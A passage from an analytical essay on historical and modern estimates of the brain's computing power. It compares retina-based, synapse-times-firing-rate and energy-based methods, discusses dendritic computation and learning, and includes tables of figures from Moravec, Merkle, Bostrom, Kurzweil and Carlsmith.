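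The networks' computation may also be too low an estimate for the retina. They handled a narrow set of scenes, without colour, and the 2,500-cell version assumes one input pixel per ganglion cell. A human retina has about five cones per ganglion cell, so using one pixel per cone would require at least five times as much computation. The early versions also had no mechanism for adapting to changes in brightness. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms* (2024) found that adding one improved predictions for primate cells, although Markus Meister expected adaptation to add little to the total computation. Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells by 2020, and he still thought the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's signals in every condition.

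A lower estimate follows from what Baccus and Meister consider sufficient. Baccus thought a model of the whole retina would need roughly one simple unit per cell, and possibly fewer, with each unit applying a filter and a threshold. If the retina has a billion synapses, as Sarpeshkar estimated, and the model does one multiplication and one addition per synapse every 10 milliseconds, it needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. This is 200 times Moravec's figure and a fiftieth of the convolutional network's. The origin of the synapse count is unknown, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. Still, it suggests that Moravec's number is too low for reproducing everything the retina sends to the brain, and that the networks' numbers are probably too high. Multiplying the estimate by 10,000 to scale from the retina to the brain gives 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

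### How the rest of the brain differs

If Sarpeshkar's count is right, the average neuron in the brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as one in the retina. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains neurons with tens of thousands of inputs, but he was more worried about feedback. Signals in the retina run almost entirely in one direction, from the light-sensitive cells to the optic nerve, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back and forth. In circuits like that, the exact millisecond of an impulse might matter, and a model that averages over 10 milliseconds would miss it. Running the same model in one-millisecond steps would take ten times as much computation, though Baccus expected that programmers could find some way to track timing without simulating the neurons' biology in detail.

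The retina also learns very little. It adapts to light and to the statistics of its surroundings, but researchers who looked for more sophisticated learning there, such as the storage of images, didn't find it, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). Moravec's 100 instructions cover a fixed program. If the brain has to keep adjusting its synapses while it works, those adjustments need additional computing that the retinal estimate leaves out. Chichilnisky considered the difference between the retina and the rest of the brain one of degree, because the ability to change takes resources and would have evolved only where it was useful.

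Retinal neurons also signal differently. Apart from the ganglion cells and some of the cells that inhibit them, they mostly pass on smoothly varying voltages over very short distances instead of firing impulses. Some large neurons in the cortex also do part of their processing separately in different branches. Meister thought that replacing one simple model neuron with two would capture this fairly well, which only doubles the computation.

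None of the three retina specialists rejected the comparison. Chichilnisky called the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for what there is to understand in the brain. Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons need about as much computing as retinal ones, and thought a comparison by volume might work. Meister didn't think the retina was especially simple, since it has a hundred or so cell types, and was sympathetic to using it to set an upper limit.

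Bostrom's defence of the retinal method would also support treating its result as an upper limit. He attributed the thousandfold gap between his own synapse calculation and Moravec's total to redundancy. Many neurons have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer could replace the whole group with something simpler. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex and, if anything, expected the reverse, because edge detection is a low-level task that evolution and learning have presumably optimised more than abstract thought. If the cortex is at least as redundant as the retina, scaling up from the retina cannot give a figure that is too low.

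Moravec made much the same argument in his exchange with Anders Sandberg, suggesting that the retina is denser in computation than average nerve tissue because vision matters so much. Sandberg agreed that the retina is highly optimised but drew the opposite conclusion, that such a specialised and uniform structure could bias the estimate.

Bostrom's argument is plausible, and neuroscience lends it some support. Meister also thought that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable because single neurons are unreliable. In the retina, by contrast, neighbouring ganglion cells of the same type barely overlap in what they cover. But the argument only addresses how much of the computing is duplicated, and doesn't establish how much there is in total. Even if cortical neurons duplicate much of each other's work, each could still do far more computing than a retinal neuron.

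Moravec's estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina, spread over its billion synapses, comes to one instruction per synapse per second. Bostrom assumed that the brain has 5 × 10^14 synapses. If they are at least as redundant as those in the retina, the brain needs at most 5 × 10^14 instructions per second, five times Moravec's total. The neuron-based method that Bostrom described actually gives a limit of 10^12, which would require each brain synapse to be 500 times as redundant as a retinal one. If the retina needs 2 × 10^11 operations per second instead of 10^9, the limit for the brain rises to 10^17, the same as in Bostrom's synapse calculation.

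The premise is hard to check directly. Carlsmith cites evidence that about ten variables can summarise the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, which would imply enormous redundancy. Meister, in his 2025 article, is sceptical of such findings. He points out that an experiment in which an animal does one simple task can't reveal everything its neurons can represent. The primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eye first reach the cortex, has somewhere between 300 and 3,000 neurons for every fibre of the optic nerve. We can't tell from the number of neurons alone whether they are redundant copies or extract hundreds of new features at each point of the image.

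### Estimates from other abilities

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain, yet played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that a human brain applies itself to "the strange problems of chess" at one thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that Deep Blue's near parity with Kasparov supported his estimate.

Kasparov's match against Deep Blue doesn't support Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, because he calculated Kasparov's efficiency by dividing Deep Blue's speed by that estimate. If the brain ran at 10^13 instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about a third, and at 10^17 it would have been about one in 30,000. Nobody has an independent measurement that makes one of these figures more believable than the other. At most, the comparison counts against estimates below 3 ×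 10^12 instructions per second, and only if playing like Kasparov requires as much computing as Deep Blue's search through moves. Carlsmith doubts that board games are a good guide, since the brain didn't evolve to play them.

Instead of the retina, Kurzweil used a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The simulation represented about 10^4 neurons and needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 for the brain. But it's hard to extrapolate from the cerebellum to the whole brain, because it has about 80% of the brain's neurons and only about 10% of its mass, and most of its neurons are tiny cells with few synapses. At 10^4 calculations per second each, its 69 billion neurons would need 7 × 10^14. Scaling that up by mass instead of by neuron count gives 7 × 10^15 for the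 brain, seven times Kurzweil's result.

For hearing, Kurzweil relied on software that the engineer Lloyd Watts had modelled on the early stages of the human auditory system. The program needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person can. Kurzweil took the corresponding regions to be 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. He published this estimate in 2005, too late to influence the forecasts of the 1990s, but it does not depend on the retina and it matches Moravec's figure.

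Another estimate from hearing makes the agreement look less impressive. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, pointed out in 2019 that a speech-recognition system of roughly human accuracy ran on about 10^9 FLOP/s. He assumed that people use more than 0.1% of the brain for the same task, and estimated 10^12 FLOP/s or less for the whole brain. Two hearing tasks that supposedly use similar shares of the brain thus give totals a hundredfold apart. Locating sounds may be unusually demanding, since it depends on tiny differences in arrival time between the ears. Owls can detect differences of less than ten microseconds, a hundredth of the length of a nerve impulse.

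Carlsmith's own comparison uses image recognition. A network called EfficientNet-B2 put the right label among its five best guesses for about 95% of the photographs in a standard test, roughly as well as a person. It used 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching them would take 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does this sort of work and how much more computing a network would need to recognise things as flexibly as people do. In his middle case, the share is 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the network needs 100 times as much computing. That gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the task and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. His other guesses give estimates for the brain from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

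The weak point is the share of the visual cortex's work that the network does, and better data might not fix it. The visual cortex does many things besides labelling pictures, and about half its neurons respond only weakly or unreliably to pictures. In one monkey study Carlsmith cites, only 166 of 307 neurons passed a modest test of how much the image affected their firing. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) similarly kept 14,504 of 29,608 neurons recorded in mice. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He takes the result as slight evidence that estimates up to 10^17 aren't much too low, because a substantially higher total would require the network to do only a tiny fraction of the primary visual cortex's work.

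| Ability | Computing it needs, per second | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, per second | Independent of the retinal estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Moravec) | 3 × 10^12 instructions | 1/30, derived from his retinal estimate | 10^14 | No |
| Simulated patch of cerebellum (Kurzweil) | 10^8 calculations | 10^4 of 10^11 neurons | 10^15 | Yes |
| Locating sounds (Watts, cited by Kurzweil) | 10^11 calculations | 0.1% | 10^14 | Yes |
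| Recognising speech (Drexler) | 10^9 FLOPs | More than 0.1% | Below 10^12 | Yes |
| Recognising images (Carlsmith) | 10^11 to 10^13 FLOPs | 0.003% to 1% | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Yes |

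## Multiplying synapses by firing rates

Scaling up from the retina requires a guess about how one part of the brain compares with the rest. Most of the forecasters avoided that guess by counting signals throughout the whole brain. They used versions of a single formula:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per synaptic event.

Suppose a neuron's axon forms 1,000 synapses and the neuron fires five times a second. The neuron then causes 5,000 synaptic events per second, and a brain of 10^11 such neurons produces 5 × 10^14. If a computer needs two operations to reproduce each event, matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second. Anatomists and physiologists can in principle measure every number in this calculation except the operations per event, which depends on how much of the event a computer has to reproduce.

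### The forecasters' inputs

Merkle described the method as counting the synapses and guessing how fast they work. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second, citing a standard neuroscience textbook, and got 10^16 synapse operations per second.

Mead gave the same total a year later, 10^16 operations per second, but his inputs multiply to 10^17. He wrote that the brain has about 10^16 synapses and that an impulse reaches each one about ten times a second. Carlsmith noticed the mismatch. Mead also used the 10^16 total to calculate the energy used per operation, so the error is probably in the number of synapses. With 10^15 synapses, his calculation would be identical to Merkle's.

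Freitas assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. That makes 10^13 synapses, a hundredth of Merkle's number. At ten impulses per second and one bit per impulse, this comes to his 10^14 bits per second.

Sarpeshkar's calculation covered only the cortex. He multiplied 2.4 × 10^14 synapses "in each cortex of the brain" by a firing rate of 7.5 Hz, the middle of a range from 5 to 10 Hz. The total is 3.6 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second if "each cortex" means each half of the cortex, and 1.8 × 10^15 if it means the whole. In 2010 he used the same number, 240 trillion, for all the synapses in the brain.

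Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, by 100 Hz and by "say, 5 bits" per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he rounded to 10^17 and called "ops". Kurzweil's 1999 estimate used fewer synapses, 1,000 for each of 10^11 neurons, but a higher rate of 200 calculations per second at each one, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He had already assumed the same total of 10^14 synapses in his essay of about 1992.

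People also did this calculation informally, including on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology. In the post *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, Witham (1997) remembered predicting in the late 1970s that computers would be able to simulate a brain in real time by about 2025. Another member had got the same result. Witham's new version allowed 100 calculations per second for each of 10^13 synapses, or 10^15 operations per second. In the post *UPLOAD*, Leitl (1997) wanted enough detail to copy a person's brain into a computer. He assumed 10^15 synapses and 100 operations per synapse every millisecond, which gave 10^20 operations per second. He estimated that an ordinary PC of the time would have needed 32,000 years to simulate one second.

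| Author and year | Synapses | Times per second | Counted each time | Product | Figure the author gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10^17 | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit | 10^14 | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Leitl, 1997 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 100 operations | 10^20 | 10^20 |
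| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 2.4 × 10^14 per "cortex" | 7.5 | 1 synaptic operation | 1.8 or 3.6 × 10^15 | A few times 10^15 |
| Witham, 1997 | 10^13 | 100 | 1 calculation | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |

Several of these totals lie close to 10^16, but their agreement is weak evidence for that number, because they would all be wrong if their shared method were wrong. As Carlsmith points out about estimates of this kind, they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, and hardly at all in their method.

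### Counting neurons and synapses

The number of neurons is the least troublesome input. The modern count of 86 billion, give or take about 8 billion, comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. The usual assumption of 100 billion is about 16% too high, which makes no difference at this level of precision. Freitas and Witham assumed 10 billion, which is too low by a factor of almost nine.

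Synapses are much harder to count. Pakkenberg and colleagues, in a 2002 article that Carlsmith cites, explain that synapses are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and that they begin to decay shortly after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or between 10^14 and 10^15 for the brain. The 2013 edition of the textbook Merkle relied on gives the same range. Merkle's figure of 10^15 is at the top of that range, Bostrom's is in the middle and Kurzweil's is at the bottom.

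*Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, which includes Sarpeshkar's 2.4 × 10^14. A rough check using neuron counts also favours the lower part of the textbook's range. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, most of which have few synapses, and the rest of the brain has about 17 billion. If each of those 17 billion had 10,000 synapses, the most the textbook allows for an average neuron, they would have 1.7 × 10^14 in total. Multiplying 10,000 by all 86 billion neurons gives five times as many, because it counts the small cells of the cerebellum as if they were large cells in the cortex.

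The figure of 5,000 synapses per neuron is also ambiguous, because every synapse connects two neurons, one that sends and one that receives. 10^11 neurons have 5 × 10^14 synapses if the 5,000 are all incoming, but only half that many if the 5,000 include both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts counts both, so it reports 3,600 to 6,400 synapses per neuron, although dividing its total number of synapses by the number of neurons gives 1,800 to 3,200.

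Published synapse counts can differ by far more than a factor of two. In a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with artificial neural networks, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers wrote that the adult brain has about 10 trillion synapses. He also wrote that the average neuron in the cerebellum has about 25,000 synapses and that the cerebellum contains three quarters of all neurons. By those figures, the cerebellum alone would have 1.6 × 10^15 synapses, 160 times his total for the entire brain.

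### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second. Carlsmith cites recordings from slices of human cortex in which one fast type reached 338 Hz. But neurons in living brains usually fire at between 0.01 and 10 Hz. The rates that Bostrom and Kurzweil used are close to a neuron's maximum firing rate, not its average. In 2005 Kurzweil based a similar calculation on a "reset time" of five milliseconds, the time a neuron needs before it can fire again, which allows at most 200 impulses per second.

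Even the measured averages are probably too high, because traditional electrodes detect nearby neurons by their impulses and can easily miss those that almost never fire. If one neuron in ten fires at 10 Hz and the other nine are silent, the experimenter finds the active one and records 10 Hz, although the true average is 1 Hz. Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that recordings may overlook large numbers of such silent neurons. By one estimate, they make up more than 90% of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex. They don't occur everywhere, however. The large output cells of the cerebellum, for example, stay active.

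Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, avoided electrodes altogether in a 2003 calculation based on energy. Cells run on a molecule called ATP, and Lennie estimated that the human cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of it per minute, or 5.7 × 10^19 per second. Most of this pays for keeping cells alive and ready to fire. About 13% is available for the impulses themselves, each of which costs 2.4 × 10^9 molecules once all its effects are included. Dividing one by the other gives

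0.13 × 5.7 × 10^19 ÷ (2.4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^9 impulses per second

for the whole cortex. Spread over roughly 19 billion cortical neurons, this is an average of 0.16 Hz, or one impulse every six seconds.

Lennie also calculated how much energy the cortex would need at higher firing rates. At 1.8 Hz, impulses would use about eleven times as much energy, and the cortex would need 2.3 times its normal supply. Because the cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's consumption, it alone would then use slightly more than the whole brain normally does. At 13 Hz, it would need more energy than the entire body uses.

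The same arithmetic rules out most of the rates in the table as averages for the cortex. At Merkle's 10 Hz, the cortex would use about four times as much energy as the whole brain does. At Bostrom's 100 Hz, it would use 36 times the whole brain's 20 watts, or around 700 watts. Merkle had some evidence of this in 1989, when his own energy calculation gave a total five times smaller than his synapse count did.

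Lennie's result depends on his estimate of the energy each impulse uses. When he deliberately chose values that all tended to understate this energy, the average firing rate rose to 0.94 Hz. Even that figure would have to be too low by a factor of ten for 10 Hz to be right. The calculation also covers only the cortex. The rest of the brain has about four fifths of the neurons but uses only a little over half of the energy, so less is available for each neuron, though impulses in very small cells presumably use less energy too.

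Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted nevertheless used 1 to 10 Hz. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and settles on 0.1 to 1 Hz. AI Impacts uses 0.1 to 2 Hz and multiplies this by its synapse count to get between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second.

AI Impacts warns that the average rate at synapses may differ from the average rate of neurons. For example, suppose a brain had two neurons, one that formed 10,000 synapses and fired at 2 Hz, and another that formed 1,000 and fired at 0.2 Hz. The neurons would fire at 1.1 Hz on average, but the average synapse would receive 1.8 impulses per second (20,200 impulses across 11,000 synapses). If the faster neuron formed 1,000 synapses and the slower one 10,000, the average synapse would receive only about 0.4. Multiplying by the number of synapses therefore requires the average rate at synapses,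 but all the forecasters used the average rate of neurons.

With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and Carlsmith's firing rates, the brain has between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic events per second. Merkle's inputs give ten times the top of that range, Kurzweil's twenty times, and Bostrom's fifty times. Freitas's 10^14 lies in the middle only because he assumed ten to a hundred times too few synapses and a firing rate ten to a hundred times too high, and these errors cancel.

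### The case for one addition

So far the formula measures communication, the number of messages the brain's neurons deliver each second. AI Impacts uses it this way and compares the result with a benchmark for how fast a computer can pass messages through a network. AI Impacts considers communication much easier to estimate than computation, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents what it is computing. The best supercomputer on that benchmark in late 2014 delivered 2.3 × 10^13 messages per second, slightly above the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain.

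Turning the messages into computing power requires a value for each one. The lowest is a single addition, of the synaptic weight, w, to the receiving neuron's voltage, V:

V → V + w.

Adding a synapse's weight to a neuron's total when an impulse arrives takes one FLOP. Artificial neural networks use graded numbers as inputs, so a program has to multiply each input by its weight before adding it, which takes two FLOPs. But each graded number corresponds to a firing rate, which summarizes several impulses, so the calculation still takes fewer than two FLOPs per impulse.

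A FLOP also seems to be more precise than a synapse. A standard floating-point number has 32 bits. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues that found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other researchers think some synapses may have as few as two strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. A computer can add a five-bit number in one step, so Bostrom's five bits per signal don't amount to five operations when measured in FLOPs.

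Many arriving impulses also do nothing, because a synapse releases its chemical only with a certain probability, which can be below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. Sarpeshkar's calculation assumed every synapse was always operational. A program could imitate the unreliability by drawing a random number each time an impulse arrives, and Carlsmith thinks this would take little computation. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in some more complicated way.

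### Timing

The simple rule does not account for the passage of time. Suppose that a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 10 units, that two of its synapses each add 6, and that half of any rise leaks away within 10 milliseconds. If both impulses arrive together, the voltage rises by 12 and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, only 3 units of the first rise remain when the second impulse adds 6, and the total of 9 is too low for the neuron to fire.

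Tracking the leak doesn't have to take much computation. When an impulse arrives, the program can calculate what fraction of the old voltage remains, multiply the old voltage by that fraction, and add the new weight. The voltage in this example jumps immediately and then falls, so it can cross the threshold only when an impulse arrives, and the program can skip the neuron the rest of the time.

A real synapse acts more gradually. The channels it opens let charged atoms through for some milliseconds, so the voltage may cross the threshold between incoming spikes. In 2010 Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for this response, which he assumed lasts 20 milliseconds. After adding learning and the neuron's decision to fire, he put the minimum for the brain at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and a firing rate of 5 Hz, which imply 1.2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second, so his total equals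 50 FLOPs per event. Two of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought a program could summarise the gradual response fairly easily or leave it out.

In a note to his calculation, Bostrom himself pointed out that whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive. He called this "perhaps a more serious point" than the signals that bypass synapses. He thought a simulation with one-millisecond steps would be fine enough for nearly everything except a few special tasks, such as locating sounds with two ears. His rate of 100 Hz corresponded to 10-millisecond steps, so without optimisation the finer steps would raise his total tenfold, to about 10^18. He kept the total at 10^17 because his other inputs seemed too high to him.

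This note gives the factor of 100 a second meaning. In the main text, it is the average number of impulses that reach a synapse each second, and Lennie's calculation shows that 100 is far too high. In the note, it is also the number of times per second that a computer updates each synapse, whether or not an impulse has arrived. Measuring firing rates can't refute this update rate, because it describes how the program is written. Leitl openly used the formula in this sense, with a thousand updates a second. But if most updates happen when there is no signal, it makes no sense to multiply them by five bits per signal, as Bostrom did.

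Finer timing also increases the number of simulation steps much more than the amount of information. AI Impacts notes that doubling the number of distinguishable moments at which a neuron can send a signal adds just one bit to each signal. Ten times as many moments add 3.3 bits, which would raise Bostrom's five bits per signal to 8.3 and his total to about 4 × 10^17 instead of 10^18. In 2012, Martins and colleagues estimated information rates separately for different types of neuron and arrived at about 13 bits per synaptic event.

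A program doesn't have to update every synapse at every step. One large brain simulation from 2009, which Carlsmith describes, updated each neuron every millisecond but updated a synapse only when an impulse reached it. This greatly reduces the computing needed for synapses, but the program still has to compute whether each neuron fires, and none of the formulas from the 1990s includes that computation.

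How much computation this takes depends on the model of the neuron. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, designed one that reproduces many kinds of firing pattern and takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Running it for 10^11 neurons takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, whose equations describe how channels in the membrane open and close, takes about 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

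Omitting the neuron's own updates hardly matters with Bostrom's inputs. Each neuron receives 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 impulses per second, while updating it with Izhikevich's model takes 13,000 FLOPs per second. But at an average of 1 Hz, the neuron receives only 5,000 impulses per second. If each impulse counts as one addition, the neuron's own updates take more computation than all its synapses combined. Lowering the firing rate therefore doesn't reduce the total in proportion unless the program can also avoid updating neurons at every step. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it could, by collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out in one go when it would have fired.

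### Computation in the dendrites

A single addition also leaves out any interaction between neighbouring synapses. Dendrites have their own channels, and several inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can set off a local impulse, called a dendritic spike, that they would not cause if scattered over the cell. In a 2017 study of living animals, Moore and colleagues recorded five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies.

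Kurzweil meant his 2005 estimate of 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover such interactions. Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested an argument for a much smaller number. Carlsmith illustrates it with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and allowing a generous 10 more for turning the sum into a decision brings the total to 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and makes its own decision, the branches need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs. The cell body needs 10 to add their results and 10 for the final decision, so the total is 1,120, only 11% more than without branches.

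The increase has a limit because dendrites are shaped like trees. Each branch passes its result only towards the cell body, so there can't be more decisions than inputs. Even with one decision for every input, the total would be only about eleven times as high as without dendrites. Several of Carlsmith's experts found this persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

The argument also compares the wrong totals if impulses are rare. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire at 1 Hz receives an average of one impulse per millisecond. If the neuron has 100 branches and a program recalculates all of them every millisecond at 11 FLOPs each, the program does 1,100 FLOPs per impulse, which is close to Kurzweil's number. Recalculating only the branch that received the impulse would avoid most of this work, but a dendritic spike takes time to develop and spread, so the program can't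 always skip the other branches.

Dettmers drew a far stronger conclusion from dendritic spikes. He argued that they make one neuron comparable to a small neural network with two convolutional layers, and that estimates like Kurzweil's rest on long-outdated neuroscience. He estimated the brain's processing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, which he considered a lower bound. That is at least a million FLOPs for each synaptic event at modern estimates of firing rates. His evidence shows that dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body, but a computer may not need to run a convolutional network to replace them, since systems with similar structures can require different amounts of arithmetic.

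Beniaguev and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a 2020 preprint. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the cortex would respond to random inputs. They needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. It predicted the timing of impulses very accurately and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

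Carlsmith worked out what the network costs to run. For every millisecond of activity, its first layer applies 128 filters to the last 35 time steps of 1,278 synaptic inputs:

1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition.

The other six layers need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million more multiplications. The total is about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons it would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twenty thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate. If each input received one impulse per second, the network would use about 16 million FLOPs per synaptic event.

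Some of this computation is easy to avoid. At one impulse per second, the 1,278 inputs receive only about 45 impulses in 35 milliseconds, and the first layer's other input values are all zeros. A program that skipped the zeros would need fewer than 6,000 additions in that layer instead of 5.7 million multiplications and additions. But the remaining layers would still bring the brain's total to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so wasted arithmetic in the first layer is not the main reason for the high figure.

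Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose channels stay open for a relatively long time. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors' effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Because the same training method produced a small network when the cell's behaviour was simpler, the difficulty is hard to attribute to a general weakness of the method.

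The preprint still gives only an upper limit for this cell. It anticipates that someone might find a much smaller network, and the data were released to help. The network also had to match individual impulses and the exact voltage, although the neurons downstream receive only the impulses and may not depend on the timing of every one. The cell was itself a simulation, and the network ran about 2,000 times faster than that simulation, which already showed that much of the detail in a biological model can be unnecessary.

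Other researchers have used simpler models to predict the behaviour of detailed neuron simulations. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variation in a simulated cell's response with a two-layer model, and 82% with a one-layer model. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues used inputs designed to resemble those in a living brain, and found that a single nonlinear operation for the whole dendritic tree predicted over 90% of another simulated cell's voltage. The cells differed, and both targets were easier than Beniaguev's millisecond-by-millisecond match, but the results suggest that the last few per cent of accuracy may require most of the computing.

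To help decide the matter, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron a task that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that one neuron is equivalent to a large network. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Something that takes a big computer to predict can't necessarily do what the computer does. Carlsmith's example is a supercomputer predicting a hurricane.

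### Learning

Of the calculations from the 1990s, only Leitl's makes a separate allowance for changing the strength of synapses. Yet a brain that couldn't learn would not match human abilities for long. Bostrom expected the brain to use very few learning rules, perhaps only two or three, but he added nothing to his total for applying them.

The best-known candidates for the brain's learning rules are Hebbian rules, in which a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, sometimes together with a reward signal. Carlsmith estimates that each update takes three to five FLOPs. If every synaptic event triggered an update, an event that otherwise took one FLOP would take four to six. Artificial networks usually learn by working backwards from the error in the output, which roughly doubles the computing compared with running the network once. Three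 of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a similar figure for the brain. A more elaborate theory, by Benna and Fusi, gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't erase old ones. It might multiply the computing required by 2 to 30.

Slow changes in the wiring add almost nothing to the computation required. In adult mice, 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappear over two weeks, and about as many new ones form. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses were replaced over the same period, the brain would gain about 40 million synapses per second and lose as many. Even at 100,000 FLOPs for each gain or loss, this would take less than 10^13 FLOP/s. It is harder to rule out a large amount of computation inside synapses between visible changes. Some forms of learning depend on differences of a few milliseconds between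 impulses, and a synapse may have to store information about recent activity long before its strength changes.

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each synaptic event. With 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which he thinks could plausibly cover learning and firing decisions as well. The forecasters' main results span the same range, but Bostrom reached 10^17 by assuming that neurons fire a hundred times a second with five bits per signal, while Carlsmith reaches it by assuming that they fire once a second and that each impulse arriving at a synapse takes a hundred FLOPs.

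## Dividing the brain's power by the cost of a nerve impulse

Merkle's third method avoids guessing an average firing rate. The brain runs on a known amount of power and every impulse uses some energy, so dividing the power by the energy of one impulse gives the maximum number of impulses the brain can produce per second. The actual number could be much lower.

### Merkle's calculation

Merkle took the brain's total power, about 25 watts, from a textbook. He rounded it down to 10 watts because a significant part of that power does no useful computation.

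A fatty wrapping called myelin insulates many of the brain's long nerve fibres. About every millimetre, the wrapping has a gap called a node of Ranvier, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle used this jump as his basic step and called it a "Ranvier op".

The energy of a jump depends on the membrane's capacitance. The membrane is a thin insulating film with salty water on both sides, and it can hold extra positive charge on one side and extra negative charge on the other. Its capacitance, C, is the amount of charge it takes to change the voltage between the two sides by one volt. The larger the capacitance, the more ions (charged atoms) have to cross to change the voltage by a given amount. During an impulse, sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage, and then potassium ions flow out and lower it again. Both flows run downhill in energy, so the cell doesn't have to power them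 at the time. But afterward the cell has too much sodium and too little potassium, and molecular pumps in the membrane have to use energy to put the ions back.

A membrane has a capacitance of about 10^-14 farads per square micrometre. Merkle assumed a node with a surface area of 30 square micrometres, which gives 3 × 10^-13 farads. The myelin-wrapped stretch that follows is 500 times as long, but the myelin thickens the insulation and cuts the capacitance per square micrometre by a factor of 250. The stretch therefore has twice the node's capacitance, and the two together have 9 × 10^-13 farads.

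The inside of a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium is also more concentrated outside, which pushes it inwards as strongly as another 50 millivolts would, so the total is 0.11 volts. Merkle used the formula for the energy stored in a capacitor:

½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

Ten watts is ten joules per second, enough for 10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Each jump covers a millimetre, so the brain's impulses can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres every second.

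Merkle was estimating an upper bound, so he tried to err on the high side. He chose what he considered a small node and noted that larger fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy. He thought the bound "unlikely to be in error by more than an order of magnitude".

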